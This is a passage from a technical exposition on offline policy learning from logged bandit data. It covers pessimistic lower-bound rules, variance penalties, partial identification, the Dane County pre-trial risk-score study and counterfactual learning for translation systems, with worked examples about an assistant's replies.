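The doubly robust estimate for "always C" was 1.0, the same as the raw acceptance rate, so a better estimator may not be enough to stop a learner from choosing C. The learner can also use a rule called pessimism. It subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each policy's estimate, which gives a lower confidence bound, and picks the policy with the highest bound.

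### The rule and its guarantee

Let V̂(π) be the estimated value of policy π and R(π) its margin. The learner chooses the policy π̂ that maximises

V̂(π) − R(π)

The margins must be wide enough that, with high probability, every candidate's estimate is within R(π) of its true value V(π) at the same time. Margins that are each reliable for a policy picked in advance aren't enough, because the learner searches through all the candidates and some of their estimates will be too high by chance.

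Suppose the margins do hold, and let π* be the best candidate. Then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − R(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2R(π*)

The chosen policy's true value is at least its lower bound. That bound is at least as high as the bound for π*, the best candidate, because the learner chose the policy with the highest bound. The estimate for π* is at most R(π*) too low, and the lower bound subtracts another R(π*) from it. The learner therefore loses at most 2R(π*) compared with π*.

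No other policy's margin appears in the result, so pessimism needs only single-policy coverage. A bad policy with poor coverage has a wide margin, which lowers its bound and makes the learner less likely to choose it. A greedy learner takes the highest estimate regardless of its margin, and the usual guarantee for it is twice the widest margin among all the candidates.

The proof also works if π* is any other candidate. So if the log barely covers the best policy but covers a nearly-best one well, the learner will do almost as well as the nearly-best one. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses the same argument when a policy's value is a measure of risk instead of an average, with a margin that bounds the error in the whole distribution of rewards.

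### The three replies again

For an acceptance rate based on n uses, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 per cent margin of √(log(2/0.05)/(2n)).

| Reply | Uses | Rate in the log | Margin | Lower bound | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.70 | 0.045 | 0.655 | 0.70 |
| B | 96 | 0.75 | 0.139 | 0.611 | 0.75 |
| C | 4 | 1.00 | 0.679 | 0.321 | 0.40 |

The learner now chooses A and avoids C. C would have beaten A only if all 16 of its uses had succeeded, and with a true rate of 0.40, the chance of that is less than one in two million.

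But the learner also misses B, the best reply, and so loses 5 percentage points, well within the 28 that the guarantee allows. If B's acceptance rate stayed the same, B would need about 204 uses to overtake A's present bound. If the developer let the old assistant run for longer, A's margin would shrink too, and the learner would not choose B until the log held about 3,500 requests.

Each of these margins holds with 95 per cent probability on its own, so all three hold together with at least 85 per cent probability. Raising the joint probability to 95 per cent lowers the bounds to 0.648, 0.592 and 0.226, and A still has the highest.

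The developer could also keep the old assistant as it is. Users accepted 706 of its 1,000 replies, which gives a lower bound of 0.663, higher than the bound for any of the three replies. Choosing strictly by the lower bound therefore means keeping the old assistant. Its mix of replies has a true acceptance rate of 0.704, slightly higher than the rate for always using A.

According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the rule works well in such cases partly because it gives an advantage to the actions that the old policy took most often, whose margins are narrowest. This helps if the old policy was competent. The dataset provides no reward estimate for an action that the old policy never took. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) sets the estimated reward of such an action to 0 and its penalty to 1, so the rule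 could never choose reply D.

### Penalising variance

Hoeffding's margins are wide because they allow for any pattern of rewards between 0 and 1. A margin based on the variance of the logged rewards is usually narrower, but it has to be calculated carefully. For example, subtracting 1.96 standard errors from each mean would give lower bounds of 0.670 for A, 0.663 for B and 1.00 for C, because C's four outcomes are identical and so have no variance.

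Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, avoid this by calculating the variance over the whole log. Let u be a record's reward multiplied by its clipped importance weight, which is zero if the new policy would never have taken the logged action. Their learner maximises

average of u − λ · √(variance of u / n)

For "always C", four records have u = 250 and the other 996 have u = 0. The square root is therefore 0.499, compared with 0.085 for B and 0.017 for A.

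When the learner chooses among the three fixed replies, its choice depends on the penalty multiplier λ. It picks C below 0.60, B between 0.60 and 0.73, and A above 0.73. For 95 per cent confidence, the theorem that justifies the penalty would require a λ of at least 9.8 and a further term that grows with the clipping limit. A learner that chose B from this log would therefore be using a penalty far too weak for the theorem's guarantee to hold.

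Swaminathan and Joachims held back a quarter of the log and used it to test several values of λ. When coverage is thin, this can bring the original problem back. In about 42 per cent of random splits of the example log, three uses of C land in the training part and one in the held-back part. C's estimated acceptance rate is then 1.0 in both parts, so little or no penalty scores best in the test.

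How the developer codes the feedback also matters. Suppose the log records a loss of 1 for a correction and 0 for everything else, and the learner minimises the weighted loss. Reply D never occurs in the log, so all its weights are zero, and it gets an estimated loss of zero, the best possible, with no variance. Swaminathan and Joachims prevent this by rescaling losses to run from −1 (best) to 0 (worst), so that missing evidence counts as the worst outcome.

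They tested the method, which they call POEM, on four public datasets in which each item can have several labels. They trained a logging policy on 5 per cent of the training data, then ran it over the full training set four times. On each run they sampled labels according to the policy's probabilities and recorded only how many labels were wrong. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per item when they trained with a standard batch optimiser.

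| Method | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| Weighting without a penalty | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| Weighting with the variance penalty | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Supervised training on the correct labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

The penalty gave a statistically significant improvement on every dataset. It cut errors by 22 per cent on TMC but by only 0.3 to 3 per cent on the others, and most of the gain over the logging policy came from the weighting. With a different optimiser, the penalty helped more on LYRL and on Scene, where errors fell from 1.519 to 1.143, but less on the other two.

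Swaminathan and Joachims also made the logging policy less and less random. Their method's advantage shrank until the method only matched a policy that always gave the answer the logging policy was most likely to give.

Later work has built on the same penalty. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) points out that when the variance is small enough, the error bound shrinks as 1/n, much faster than the usual 1/√n. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) reapplies a variance-penalised rule after each round of new data, so the policy changes more cautiously where coverage is poor than where the data support a change.

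### Policy learning without overlap

Clipping keeps the weights manageable but adds a bias. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, argue that the loss may then no longer depend only on how well the log covers the best policy. They leave the weights unclipped and estimate each policy's value with a doubly robust estimator. The margin is β · V(π), where β is a multiplier and V(π) is here a measure of coverage. For a policy that picks one action in each context, its main component is

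√(coverage coefficient of π / n)

This expression also appeared in the error bound from Jiang and Xie. V(π) is the largest of three quantities. The second is a version of the first that uses only the records where the logged action matches the policy's choice, and the third can be the largest only if some propensities are below 1/n. None of them uses the rewards, so a run of lucky rewards can't shrink the margin. In the three-reply example, V(π) is 0.03 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.50 for C. If a policy would take an action with zero propensity in any logged context, the method sets its estimated value to minus infinity, which rules it out.

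As in the short proof above, the learner loses at most 2βV(π*) with high probability. The multiplier β grows with the square root of d, the Natarajan dimension, which measures how flexible the set of candidate policies is. If the best policy's action has a propensity of at least c in every context, the loss is at most about √(d/(cn)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The corresponding bound for greedy learning replaces c with the smallest propensity of *any* action.

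Jin and colleagues also prove that every learning method has an expected loss of at least 0.12 · √(d/(cn)) on some problem of this kind. Pessimism therefore achieves the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

The theorem's constants are large. For the three-reply log, where d = 1, β must be about 54 for 95 per cent confidence. Even A's margin is then 1.8, which is useless for a rate between 0 and 1, and narrowing it to 0.1 would take more than 400,000 uses of A. The lower bound for the same log is only 0.012. The theorems describe how the loss shrinks as logs grow, but a developer with 1,000 records would learn almost nothing from them.

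The method also needs the true propensities, which hospital records lack. Standard methods for handling estimated propensities assume that every action is reasonably common. When an action is rare, it is hard to tell how wrong its estimated propensity might be, or how much to widen the margin to allow for the error. Jin and colleagues leave this problem open.

The guarantee extends to logs from systems that learn as they run. Such a system tries an action less and less often once it looks inferior, so the propensities of bad actions may shrink towards zero. The guarantee still holds as long as the propensity of the best action doesn't shrink too quickly.

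In a simulation with five actions and no context, Jin and colleagues compared pessimism with greedy learning under three logging policies. When the best action made up 90 per cent of the log, greedy learning often picked a rarely tried action by mistake, which pessimism mostly avoided. When the second-best action made up 80 per cent of the log and the best only 10 per cent, both methods tended to miss the best action, but pessimism picked the second-best. When the log covered all five actions equally, the methods did about equally well. The second case resembles the choice between A and B.

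In further simulations, the best action varied with the context. Pessimism did better than greedy learning when the log covered the best actions well. When coverage alternated between good and bad actions, a small penalty helped but a large one could do harm. When the best actions were rare, both methods did poorly. In some simulations where the logging system learned as it ran, greedy learning got worse as the log grew, because poor coverage of the inferior actions still misled it.

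The last test used 33 public classification datasets. A learning system guessed the category of each item and received a simulated, noisy reward for a correct guess. Pessimism matched greedy learning when the system kept exploring every action fairly often, and beat it on many of the datasets when exploration declined faster. The multiplier β, chosen by cross-validation, ranged from 0.1 to 15, but the theorem for such logs requires more than 67. The experiments are good evidence that penalising poor coverage helps in practice, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover the policies they produced.

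### Decisions in sequence

In a longer interaction, each action affects the situation, or state, in which the next one takes place. An assistant's clarifying question, for example, determines what it knows when it answers. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the rule to such problems by subtracting a penalty at every step. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each state s and action a at step h, it calculates

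Q̂ₕ(s, a) = estimated average of [reward + V̂ₕ₊₁(next state)] − Γₕ(s, a)

where Γₕ(s, a) bounds the error of the estimate before it, and V̂ₕ₊₁ is the penalised value of continuing from the next state. The policy takes the action with the highest Q̂, and that value becomes V̂ₕ(s) for the step before. An action that leads to poorly covered states therefore looks worse even if the action itself is common.

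The loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path the best policy would take. With ten steps and a penalty of 0.02 at each, the loss is at most 0.4. The penalties add up over the steps, whereas importance weights multiply. The bound can be additive because the method pools records that reach the same state by different routes, so the state has to include everything that affects what happens next.

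Jin, Yang and Wang distinguish two sources of loss. The first, "spurious correlation", is the tendency to favour policies whose estimates happen to be too high, as with reply C. The penalties remove this source. The second, "intrinsic uncertainty", arises because the log may contain too little information about the best policy, and no method can remove it.

When rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, the penalty is large only for combinations of features that the log represents poorly, so the log need not contain every state. The penalty can also depend on the variance of what happens next, as in methods reviewed in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), so that it is smaller where the results of an action hardly vary.

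A separate penalty for every state and action can be too cautious. Suppose a clarifying question leads equally often to two kinds of user. In the log, the assistant succeeds with 70 per cent of these users overall, but the rate for either kind could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. Bounding each rate separately gives 50 per cent for both kinds, and so 50 per cent for the question, even though two rates that average 70 per cent can't both be 50.

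Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by considering whole value functions, each of which assigns values to all the states and actions together. For each policy, the learner keeps the value functions that fit the data closely enough and takes the lowest value any of them gives the starting state, which is 70 per cent in the example. It then picks the policy with the highest such value.

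Xie and colleagues prove that the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the log covers, and never much worse than the old policy if it was among the candidates. These results require a set of value functions rich enough to describe every candidate policy. The full method is too slow for large problems because it evaluates each policy separately. For a faster version, the general error bound shrinks only with the fifth root of the number of records, so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data instead of four. They did not test either version in experiments.

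### The case that greedy and optimistic rules are just as good

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether theory favours pessimism at all. They study a choice among k actions without context, where the learner picks the action with the highest value of

average reward in the log + α / √(number of uses)

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive α makes it optimistic, favoring actions with little data. Xiao and colleagues prove that all three rules are minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, meaning that, given how often each action appears in the log, no rule has a much smaller worst-case loss. This holds even for optimism, which makes sense when a learner can try an action and learn from the result but seems misguided when it can't.

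This is because the worst case includes problems where the best action is the rarest in the log. Suppose C's true acceptance rate were 0.95. Users would accept it four times out of four with 81 per cent probability, so the log could look the same as it does now. The greedy learner would correctly choose C, while the pessimistic learner would still choose A, whose acceptance rate is 25 percentage points lower.

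This result is compatible with the proof that pessimism achieves the best possible rate when other methods may not, because the two take the worst case over different sets of problems. The work on learning without overlap assumes that the best policy has a certain minimum coverage, while other policies may have almost none. Xiao and colleagues fix how many times each action was used and let any action be the best. The argument for pessimism therefore assumes that the old policy took good actions reasonably often.

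A finer comparison doesn't identify one rule that is best on every problem either. With two replies, a rule that picks the second only on strong evidence will almost never go wrong when the first is better, and a rule with the opposite bias does equally well when the second is better, but no single rule can match both. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for any rule, there are problems on which its loss exceeds that of some other minimax-optimal rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

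They can still say which problems suit each rule, by comparing upper limits on the loss.

| Rule | The limit on the loss is small when |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | at least one good action has many uses |
| Greedy | a good action and all the worse ones have many uses |
| Optimistic | all the actions worse than some good one have many uses |

The condition for pessimism is usually the easiest to meet. Suppose five of ten actions, picked at random, have unlimited data and the other five have been tried once each. The limit on loss is then lower for pessimism than for optimism in at least 99.6 per cent of cases. A lower limit doesn't guarantee a lower loss, but simulations gave a similar result. With two actions, pessimism and optimism each did best half the time, but as the number of actions grew, pessimism did best on nearly all the problems.

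Unlike random logs, real logs from a competent assistant contain good replies more often than bad ones, which strengthens the case for pessimism. The case is weaker if the assistant has a systematic gap, such as almost never asking a clarifying question when it should.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a criterion under which pessimism beats the other two rules. They divide a rule's loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. For pessimism this ratio never exceeds a modest logarithmic factor, while for the other two rules it can grow without limit. But under this criterion a large loss counts for little whenever the log contains little information about the best action, which is exactly where pessimism fails. They present the criterion as a characterisation of when pessimism helps, and it seems too closely matched to pessimism to be an independent argument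 for it.

### Regret or guaranteed value

Part of the disagreement is about what the learner should optimize. Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound gives the best guaranteed value. Regret is the difference in value between the best available policy and the chosen one, and minimizing it in the worst case also requires considering how good the alternatives might be.

If the choice is only between replies A and B, the 95 per cent margins from before put A's true rate between 0.655 and 0.745 and B's between 0.611 and 0.889. A has the higher lower bound. But a developer who chooses A could miss out on up to 0.23 (0.889 − 0.655), while one who chooses B could miss out on at most 0.13 (0.745 − 0.611). A developer who wants to minimise worst-case regret would therefore choose B.

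If we add C, whose rate could be anywhere from 0.321 to 1, the largest possible regret becomes 0.35 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.57 for C, so the same principle now gives A instead of B. This is odd, because adding a reply nobody would choose shouldn't change the choice between the other two. The guaranteed-value rule doesn't have this problem, because each reply's lower bound depends only on its own record.

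Maximising guaranteed value has some support from decision theory. Xiao and colleagues cite Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including an aversion to uncertainty, must judge each option by its lowest plausible expected value. The rule also gives more reliable predictions. The greedy learner predicted an acceptance rate of 1.00 and got 0.40, while the pessimistic learner predicted at least 0.655 and got 0.70.

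A third possibility is to minimise *average* regret, weighting the possible true rates by how plausible they are given prior beliefs and the log. The learner's choice doesn't affect the value of the best policy, so this is the same as maximising average value. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) shows that the best choice by this standard is the greedy one, which takes the action with the highest updated average and subtracts nothing for uncertainty.

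A learner that picks the reply with the highest updated average differs from the greedy learner that chose C, because updating already pulls noisy estimates towards the rate expected of a typical reply. Suppose the developer expects acceptance rates to average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, as in the earlier calculation for rare replies. The updated averages are about 0.695 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.57 for C, so the learner narrowly picks B, the right reply. If the developer had expected an average of 0.45 instead, the learner would have picked A.

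A developer who makes many small, reversible choices has good reason to go by the average, because the good choices will outweigh the occasional bad one. That reasoning is much weaker for a single launch that could do serious harm, where a guaranteed minimum may justify giving up 5 points of acceptance.

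## What can be learned when the logged rule never varied?

A confidence margin shrinks as records accumulate, but only for actions that the old policy sometimes took. Many systems follow a fixed rule that always chooses the same action in a given context. Every other action then has a propensity of zero and an undefined importance weight, however long the log is. Medical records have a similar gap for stroke patients who arrive too late for thrombolysis, but a fixed rule leaves a gap in every context.

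Data *identify* a quantity if an unlimited amount of data would determine it exactly. Under partial identification, unlimited data would only narrow the quantity to a range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, apply partial identification to logged decisions. They split a new policy's value into the part from actions the log covers, which they estimate in the usual way, and the part from actions it doesn't cover, which they can only bound.

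### Bounds from the range of the outcome

The simplest bounds, which go back to the economist Charles Manski's 1990 work, assume only that an outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value. Suppose an assistant grades requests from 1 (very vague) to 4 (very specific), and a quarter of requests fall at each level. It always asks a clarifying question at levels 1 and 2 and answers directly at levels 3 and 4. The log is long enough that we can ignore sampling error.

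| Level | What the assistant always does | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks a question | 0.80 |
| 2 | Asks a question | 0.60 |
| 3 | Answers directly | 0.72 |
| 4 | Answers directly | 0.76 |

The existing rule has a value of 0.72. The developer is considering a new policy that also answers directly at level 2. Levels 1, 3 and 4 contribute (0.80 + 0.72 + 0.76)/4, or 0.57, to the new policy's value. Nobody knows how often users would accept direct answers at level 2, but the rate must be between 0 and 1, so the new policy's value is between 0.57 and 0.82. The width of this range, 0.25, is the share of requests for which the new policy would do something the old one never did.

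Bounds like these can never show whether a change would be better or worse than the existing rule. The lower bound comes from assigning every untried action the lowest possible outcome, and the upper bound from assigning the highest. The old action's outcome can't fall outside those extremes, so the range always includes the existing rule's value, and here it extends well to either side of 0.72. To narrow the range, the developer has to assume something about how acceptance rates at different levels are related.

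### Smoothness and additivity

Khan and colleagues mainly study smoothness. They assume that the average outcome μ of an action changes by at most L for each unit of distance d between contexts:

|μ(x₁) − μ(x₂)| ≤ L · d(x₁, x₂)

Each context where the log covers the action then limits what the outcome can be elsewhere. For an uncovered context x, the lower bound is the highest value of μ̂(xᵢ) − L · d(x, xᵢ) over all covered contexts xᵢ, and the upper bound is the lowest value of μ̂(xᵢ) + L · d(x, xᵢ). Khan and colleagues prove that uncovered contexts never tighten each other's bounds, so the range can be calculated directly even for a large log.

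If the acceptance rate for direct answers changes by at most 0.05 per level, the rate at level 2 must be within 0.05 of the 0.72 observed at level 3. The table shows the resulting ranges for three policies.

| Policy | No assumption | Change of at most 0.15 per level | Change of at most 0.05 per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Answer directly at level 2 too | 0.57 to 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
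| Always answer directly | 0.37 to 0.87 | 0.62 to 0.84 | 0.69 to 0.77 |

Under the strictest assumption, answering directly at level 2 beats the existing rule even in the worst case, and this remains true as long as L is below 0.12. The log can't confirm that it is. Direct answers did 0.04 better at level 4 than at level 3, so L must be at least 0.04, but the rate could still drop sharply at level 2, where requests become vague. Khan and colleagues suggest trying several values of L to see how strong an assumption each conclusion needs. The analyst also has to choose the measure of distance, and requests that a text-matching program scores as similar may be very different to users.

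Additivity is another common assumption. Suppose the assistant asks a question only if the request is vague and the user is new. The log then has acceptance rates for direct answers in the other three cases, for example 0.80 for specific requests from experienced users, 0.70 for vague requests from experienced users and 0.74 for specific requests from new users. If the effects of vagueness and inexperience add up, vagueness lowers acceptance by 0.10 and inexperience by 0.06, so the acceptance rate for direct answers to vague requests from new users would be 0.64. Additivity gives a single number, whereas smoothness gives a range. The assumption will be wrong if new users are especially bad at spotting that the assistant has misunderstood a vague request.

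### Choosing the policy with the best worst case

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, turn such bounds into a method for choosing a policy. The analyst starts with a class F of outcome models, such as all smooth ones or all additive ones. A model m(a, x) gives the average outcome of action a in context x. Data from the old rule π₀ rule out every model that gets the old rule's own outcomes wrong, which leaves the set

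M = { m in F : m(π₀(x), x) = the average outcome observed at x, for every x }

No amount of further data from the old rule can show which model in M is right. The method therefore picks the policy that does best under the model least favourable to it:

maximise over π: the minimum over m in M of [ V(π, m) − V(π₀) ]

In the example, this means answering directly at level 2 if L is 0.05 and keeping the existing rule if L is 0.15. The log determines the existing rule's value exactly, so that value is the same under every model in M. The existing rule can therefore serve as a fallback that the method replaces only with a policy that does better under all the models.

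The guarantee follows in one line. If π̂ is the chosen policy and m* is the true model, then

V(π̂, m*) ≥ minimum over m in M of V(π̂, m) ≥ V(π₀)

The first step requires the true model to be in M, and the second requires the old rule to be among the candidate policies. The guarantee fails if the analyst assumes smoothness but the true outcomes jump.

With a finite log, the observed averages are uncertain too. Ben-Michael and colleagues replace each average with a confidence interval, which makes M larger and the method more likely to keep the old rule. Suppose the set of candidate policies is simple enough and the intervals all contain the true averages with probability 1 − α. Then, with probability nearly 1 − α, the new policy is at least as good as the old one, apart from an error that shrinks as the log grows.

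This is a form of pessimism, but part of the margin remains however long the log is. More data narrows the confidence intervals but doesn't reduce the disagreement among models about actions the old rule never took. If the best policy differs from the old rule in many cases, the method may never find it. Ben-Michael and colleagues advise against the method when the old policy varied at random, because a doubly robust method can then use the propensities and needs weaker assumptions.

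### Pre-trial risk scores in Dane County

They applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment, which judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, use when deciding whether to release people awaiting trial. One part predicts new violent crime. It adds up points for factors such as earlier violent convictions, to a maximum of 6 in these data, and flags anyone with 4 or more. The system recommends cash bail and the strictest supervision for everyone flagged, but the judge makes the final decision.

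The data came from an experiment with 1,891 first arrests, all before the same judge. The researchers showed the judge the assessment in 948 randomly chosen cases and used the rest as a control group. They did not randomise the assessment itself, so the flag always appeared at 4 points and never at 3. The control group still let them estimate how much showing the assessment changed outcomes at each score and make assumptions about those effects. The effect of a recommendation is often simpler than the risk of crime, which varies widely between people.

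They first kept the points system and looked for a better threshold. They counted a flag as a loss of 1 and a new violent crime as a loss of u, and tried values of u from 1 to 20. A flag is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a new violent crime by more than 1/u, which is about 14 percentage points when u is 7.

The smoothness limit was the largest difference in estimated effect between neighbouring scores, multiplied by a safety factor of 1 to 10. That difference was 1.6 percentage points among people without a flag and 43.3 points among people with one. With a safety factor of 3, the effect of *not* flagging someone could change by only 4.8 points from one score to the next, while the effect of flagging someone could change by 130 points, which is no restriction. The data could therefore support flagging fewer people but hardly flagging more.

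When u was 7 or less, the method raised the threshold from 4 to at least 6, even with a safety factor of 10. A threshold of 6 would remove 95 per cent of the flags. Showing the judge the assessment had no meaningful effect on violent crime except among people with the maximum score, although it made the judge much more likely to require cash bail from people with 5 points. With a safety factor of 3, the method returned to the existing threshold of 4 once u reached 13. When preventing a violent crime is given that much weight, even a small chance that the flags prevent some is enough to keep the rule.

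The result was similar when the researchers kept the threshold, changed the points and assumed that the factors' effects add together. At 80 per cent confidence, the method flagged no one when u was 1, gave less weight to past and present violence at intermediate values, and kept the original rule when u was 14 or more. But statistical tests gave some evidence that the factors interact. When the researchers allowed for interactions between pairs of factors, the method left the original rule unchanged.

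It also found little to change in the rest of the assessment. The scores for missing a court date and for any new crime each have six levels, and the log rarely shows what would happen if similar people were placed at a different level. For the overall recommendation on cash bail, the additive model could in principle identify the effect in an area of the data, but that area included only three people with a particular score for whom the system had recommended bail.

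A county has two reasons to be cautious about relying on the finding about violent crime. First, the smoothness limit for people without a flag comes entirely from those with 0 to 3 points, among whom the assessment barely changed the judge's decisions. Flat effects in that group are fairly weak evidence that effects would stay flat at 4 and 5 points. Second, the conclusion depends on u, which Ben-Michael and colleagues leave to policymakers and the communities affected. They cite a survey in which half the respondents rated being assaulted as bad as somewhere between 5 days and 6 months in detention. An assault would then be between 1/6 and 6 times as bad as a month in detention, which is low enough to favour changing the rule. But a flag does not always lead to detention. If three flags in ten led to a month in detention, for example, an assault could be up to 20 times as bad as a *flag*,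 and the method would keep the existing threshold.

### Language systems that always give their most likely output

Translation services and similar products usually show the output with the highest probability under their model, because choosing at random would sometimes show users a worse one. The log then has one output for each input, with a propensity of 1. Kreutzer and colleagues note that earlier researchers had proved that learning from such logs is impossible in general. Several experiments have nevertheless used such logs to improve language systems.

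The obvious method is to maximise the average of rₜ · π(yₜ | xₜ), where rₜ is the reward, between 0 and 1, for the logged output yₜ. In *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) prove that this method goes wrong. Suppose a log contains translations of three different sentences, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The table shows the probabilities that a flexible learner would give these translations under three objectives.

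| What the learner maximises | Rated 0.9 | Rated 0.8 | Rated 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of reward × probability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, divided by the average probability | above 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of (reward − 0.6) × probability | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the first objective, making any output with a positive reward more likely raises the score, so the learner copies the old system, including its bad translation. Dividing by the average probability fixes this, because giving probability to a bad output now lowers the score. But the learner can then get the maximum score by dropping every translation except the best-rated one, even a good one rated 0.8. The objective doesn't determine what it will produce instead, which could be worse.

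Subtracting the average reward, which is 0.6 here, compares translations of different sentences, so the result may be wrong even though it seems right. Kreutzer and colleagues describe the subtraction as a way to discourage bad outputs, but the translation rated 0.1 could be the best one available if the third sentence is hard to translate. We can't tell from the log, which has only one translation of that sentence.

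A reward model can score translations that the old system never showed, and those scores can guide which alternatives gain probability. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) tested this in simulations. It adapted a German–English system to TED talks and a French–English system to news, using BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, in place of user feedback. On the talks, the original system scored 22.8. Reweighting alone added 0.7 points, the best method with a reward model added 2.0, and tuning on the human translations added 2.8. On the news, the best method added 1.1 points, while tuning on the human translations again added 2.8.

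They also repeated the experiments with logs of randomly sampled translations. Only one of the six comparisons between the two kinds of log showed a significant difference, and they concluded that logging without randomising is acceptable. Their explanation is that different sentences provide some of the missing variation. The same German phrase occurs in many sentences, and the old system translates it differently depending on the surrounding words, so the log contains feedback on several translations of the phrase.

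A further reason may be that training adjusted very few weights in these older statistical systems, only 12 for the talks and 14 for the news. A log of 122,000 translated talk sentences, or even 30,000 news sentences, can cover every direction in such a small feature space, although it contains hardly any of the possible translations. As with linear models in general, this works only if the features capture what makes a translation good.

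Variation between sentences is also not random. The German word "Bank" can mean a bank or a bench, and a good system will translate it as "bench" mostly in sentences about parks. High ratings for those sentences don't show how well "bench" would work in a sentence about loans. The learner therefore needs an assumption about which contexts are similar, much as Khan and colleagues must choose a measure of distance.

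### Feedback on parts of an output

*Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* (Lawrence and Riezler, 2018) tested the approach on a neural network with feedback from real people. The system turns questions about places into queries for OpenStreetMap, a public map database. Few people can read these queries, so the researchers converted each one into simple statements about, for example, the town and the kind of place it would search for. Nine users marked the statements as right or wrong, taking 16 seconds per query on average.

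This feedback shows which parts of a wrong query were correct, so the learner can reinforce those parts without copying the mistake. Reweighting uses the average probability over the whole log. Recalculating that average at every training step is too slow, so the researchers used the value from a slightly earlier version of the model and updated it periodically.

The table shows the system's F1 score (out of 100), which measures how accurately it answers questions, after training on about 1,000 queries with human feedback or 22,765 with simulated feedback.

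| Training method | Human feedback | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Imitating only the fully correct queries | 57.8 | 63.2 |
| One reward for the whole query | 58.0 | 61.8 |
| A reward for each part | 58.1 | 63.9 |
| A reward for each part, with reweighting | 58.4 | 64.4 |

With human feedback, the best method improved the score by only about one point, though the gain was statistically significant. The gain with simulated feedback was seven times as large, but that log was also 23 times as long and had no human errors, so it isn't clear how much of the difference was due to human errors. Most of the simulated gain came from imitating correct queries, which doesn't require estimating how untried queries would have done.

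The improvements show how variation between inputs can make up for a logged rule that never varied. Of the questions that the system newly got right after human feedback, 90 per cent had previously failed because it used the wrong label for the kind of place. Asked for the closest florist to Manchester, for example, the original system searched for retail land, while the trained one searched for florists. The same label can recur in many questions, so the system can learn it from one and use it in another. If the old system had used the wrong label for florists in every question, the feedback would have shown that the label was wrong but not which one was right.

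### When to keep the old action or ask a person

When the log supports no alternative in a given context, keeping the old action has the advantage that its results are known. The results of passing the case to a person are not known unless the log also records how well people do on similar cases. The Dane County experiment provided this evidence. In its 943 control cases, which were chosen at random, the judge decided without the assessment, so "give no recommendation" was well covered at every score. A developer could get the same kind of evidence by sending a random sample of requests to staff before deciding which requests staff should handle permanently.

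Falling back on the old action is only as safe as that action. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that failing to find strong evidence for change does not mean the existing rule is desirable. Suppose users accept an assistant's standard reply to some request only 20 per cent of the time, and the log contains no other reply to that request. Any alternative could have an acceptance rate of 0, so the method keeps the standard reply. A developer who wanted to minimise the largest possible regret would switch, since the regret could be as high as 0.80 from keeping the reply but at most 0.20 from replacing it.

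If the old action is dangerous, the developer may be able to justify replacing it without any records of the alternative. Suppose a helpful reply is worth 1, a harmful one is worth −20, and 5 per cent of the old replies are harmful while the rest are helpful. The old action is then worth 0.95 − 1.00 = −0.05 on average. If the developer knows from a source other than the log that declining to answer is never worth less than 0, declining has the better worst case, even though the assistant has never done it.

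The calculation also requires the log to record harm. If it records only whether users corrected a reply, and users accept most wrong medical doses because they can't recognize the errors, the old action will score very well. The method will then keep that action, and patients will take wrong doses even though the guarantee holds for user acceptance.

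## Do human corrections reach beyond what the old policy did?

Human corrections can add other actions to the log even if the old policy always makes the same choice. A rating only judges the action that policy took, but someone who rewrites a reply or takes over the controls also supplies an action, which may be one the old policy would never have taken.

In the three-reply log, 270 of the 900 users who got reply A corrected it. Suppose 60 of them turned it into reply D, which the old assistant never gave. If people accept what they wrote, D suits those 60 users better than A. But this is weak evidence for giving D to everyone, because all 60 disliked A and the log doesn't show how the 630 users who accepted A would have reacted to D. Among users who got A, the acceptance rate for D could be anywhere from 7 per cent (60 out of 900) to 100 per cent.

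Corrections also occur only in contexts that the old policy reached. This hardly matters for an assistant that answers single requests, because users choose the requests, but it matters more when each action affects what comes next. If a robot always carries a tray around the left side of a table, nobody will correct how it handles the right side.

### Edits that use information the model lacks

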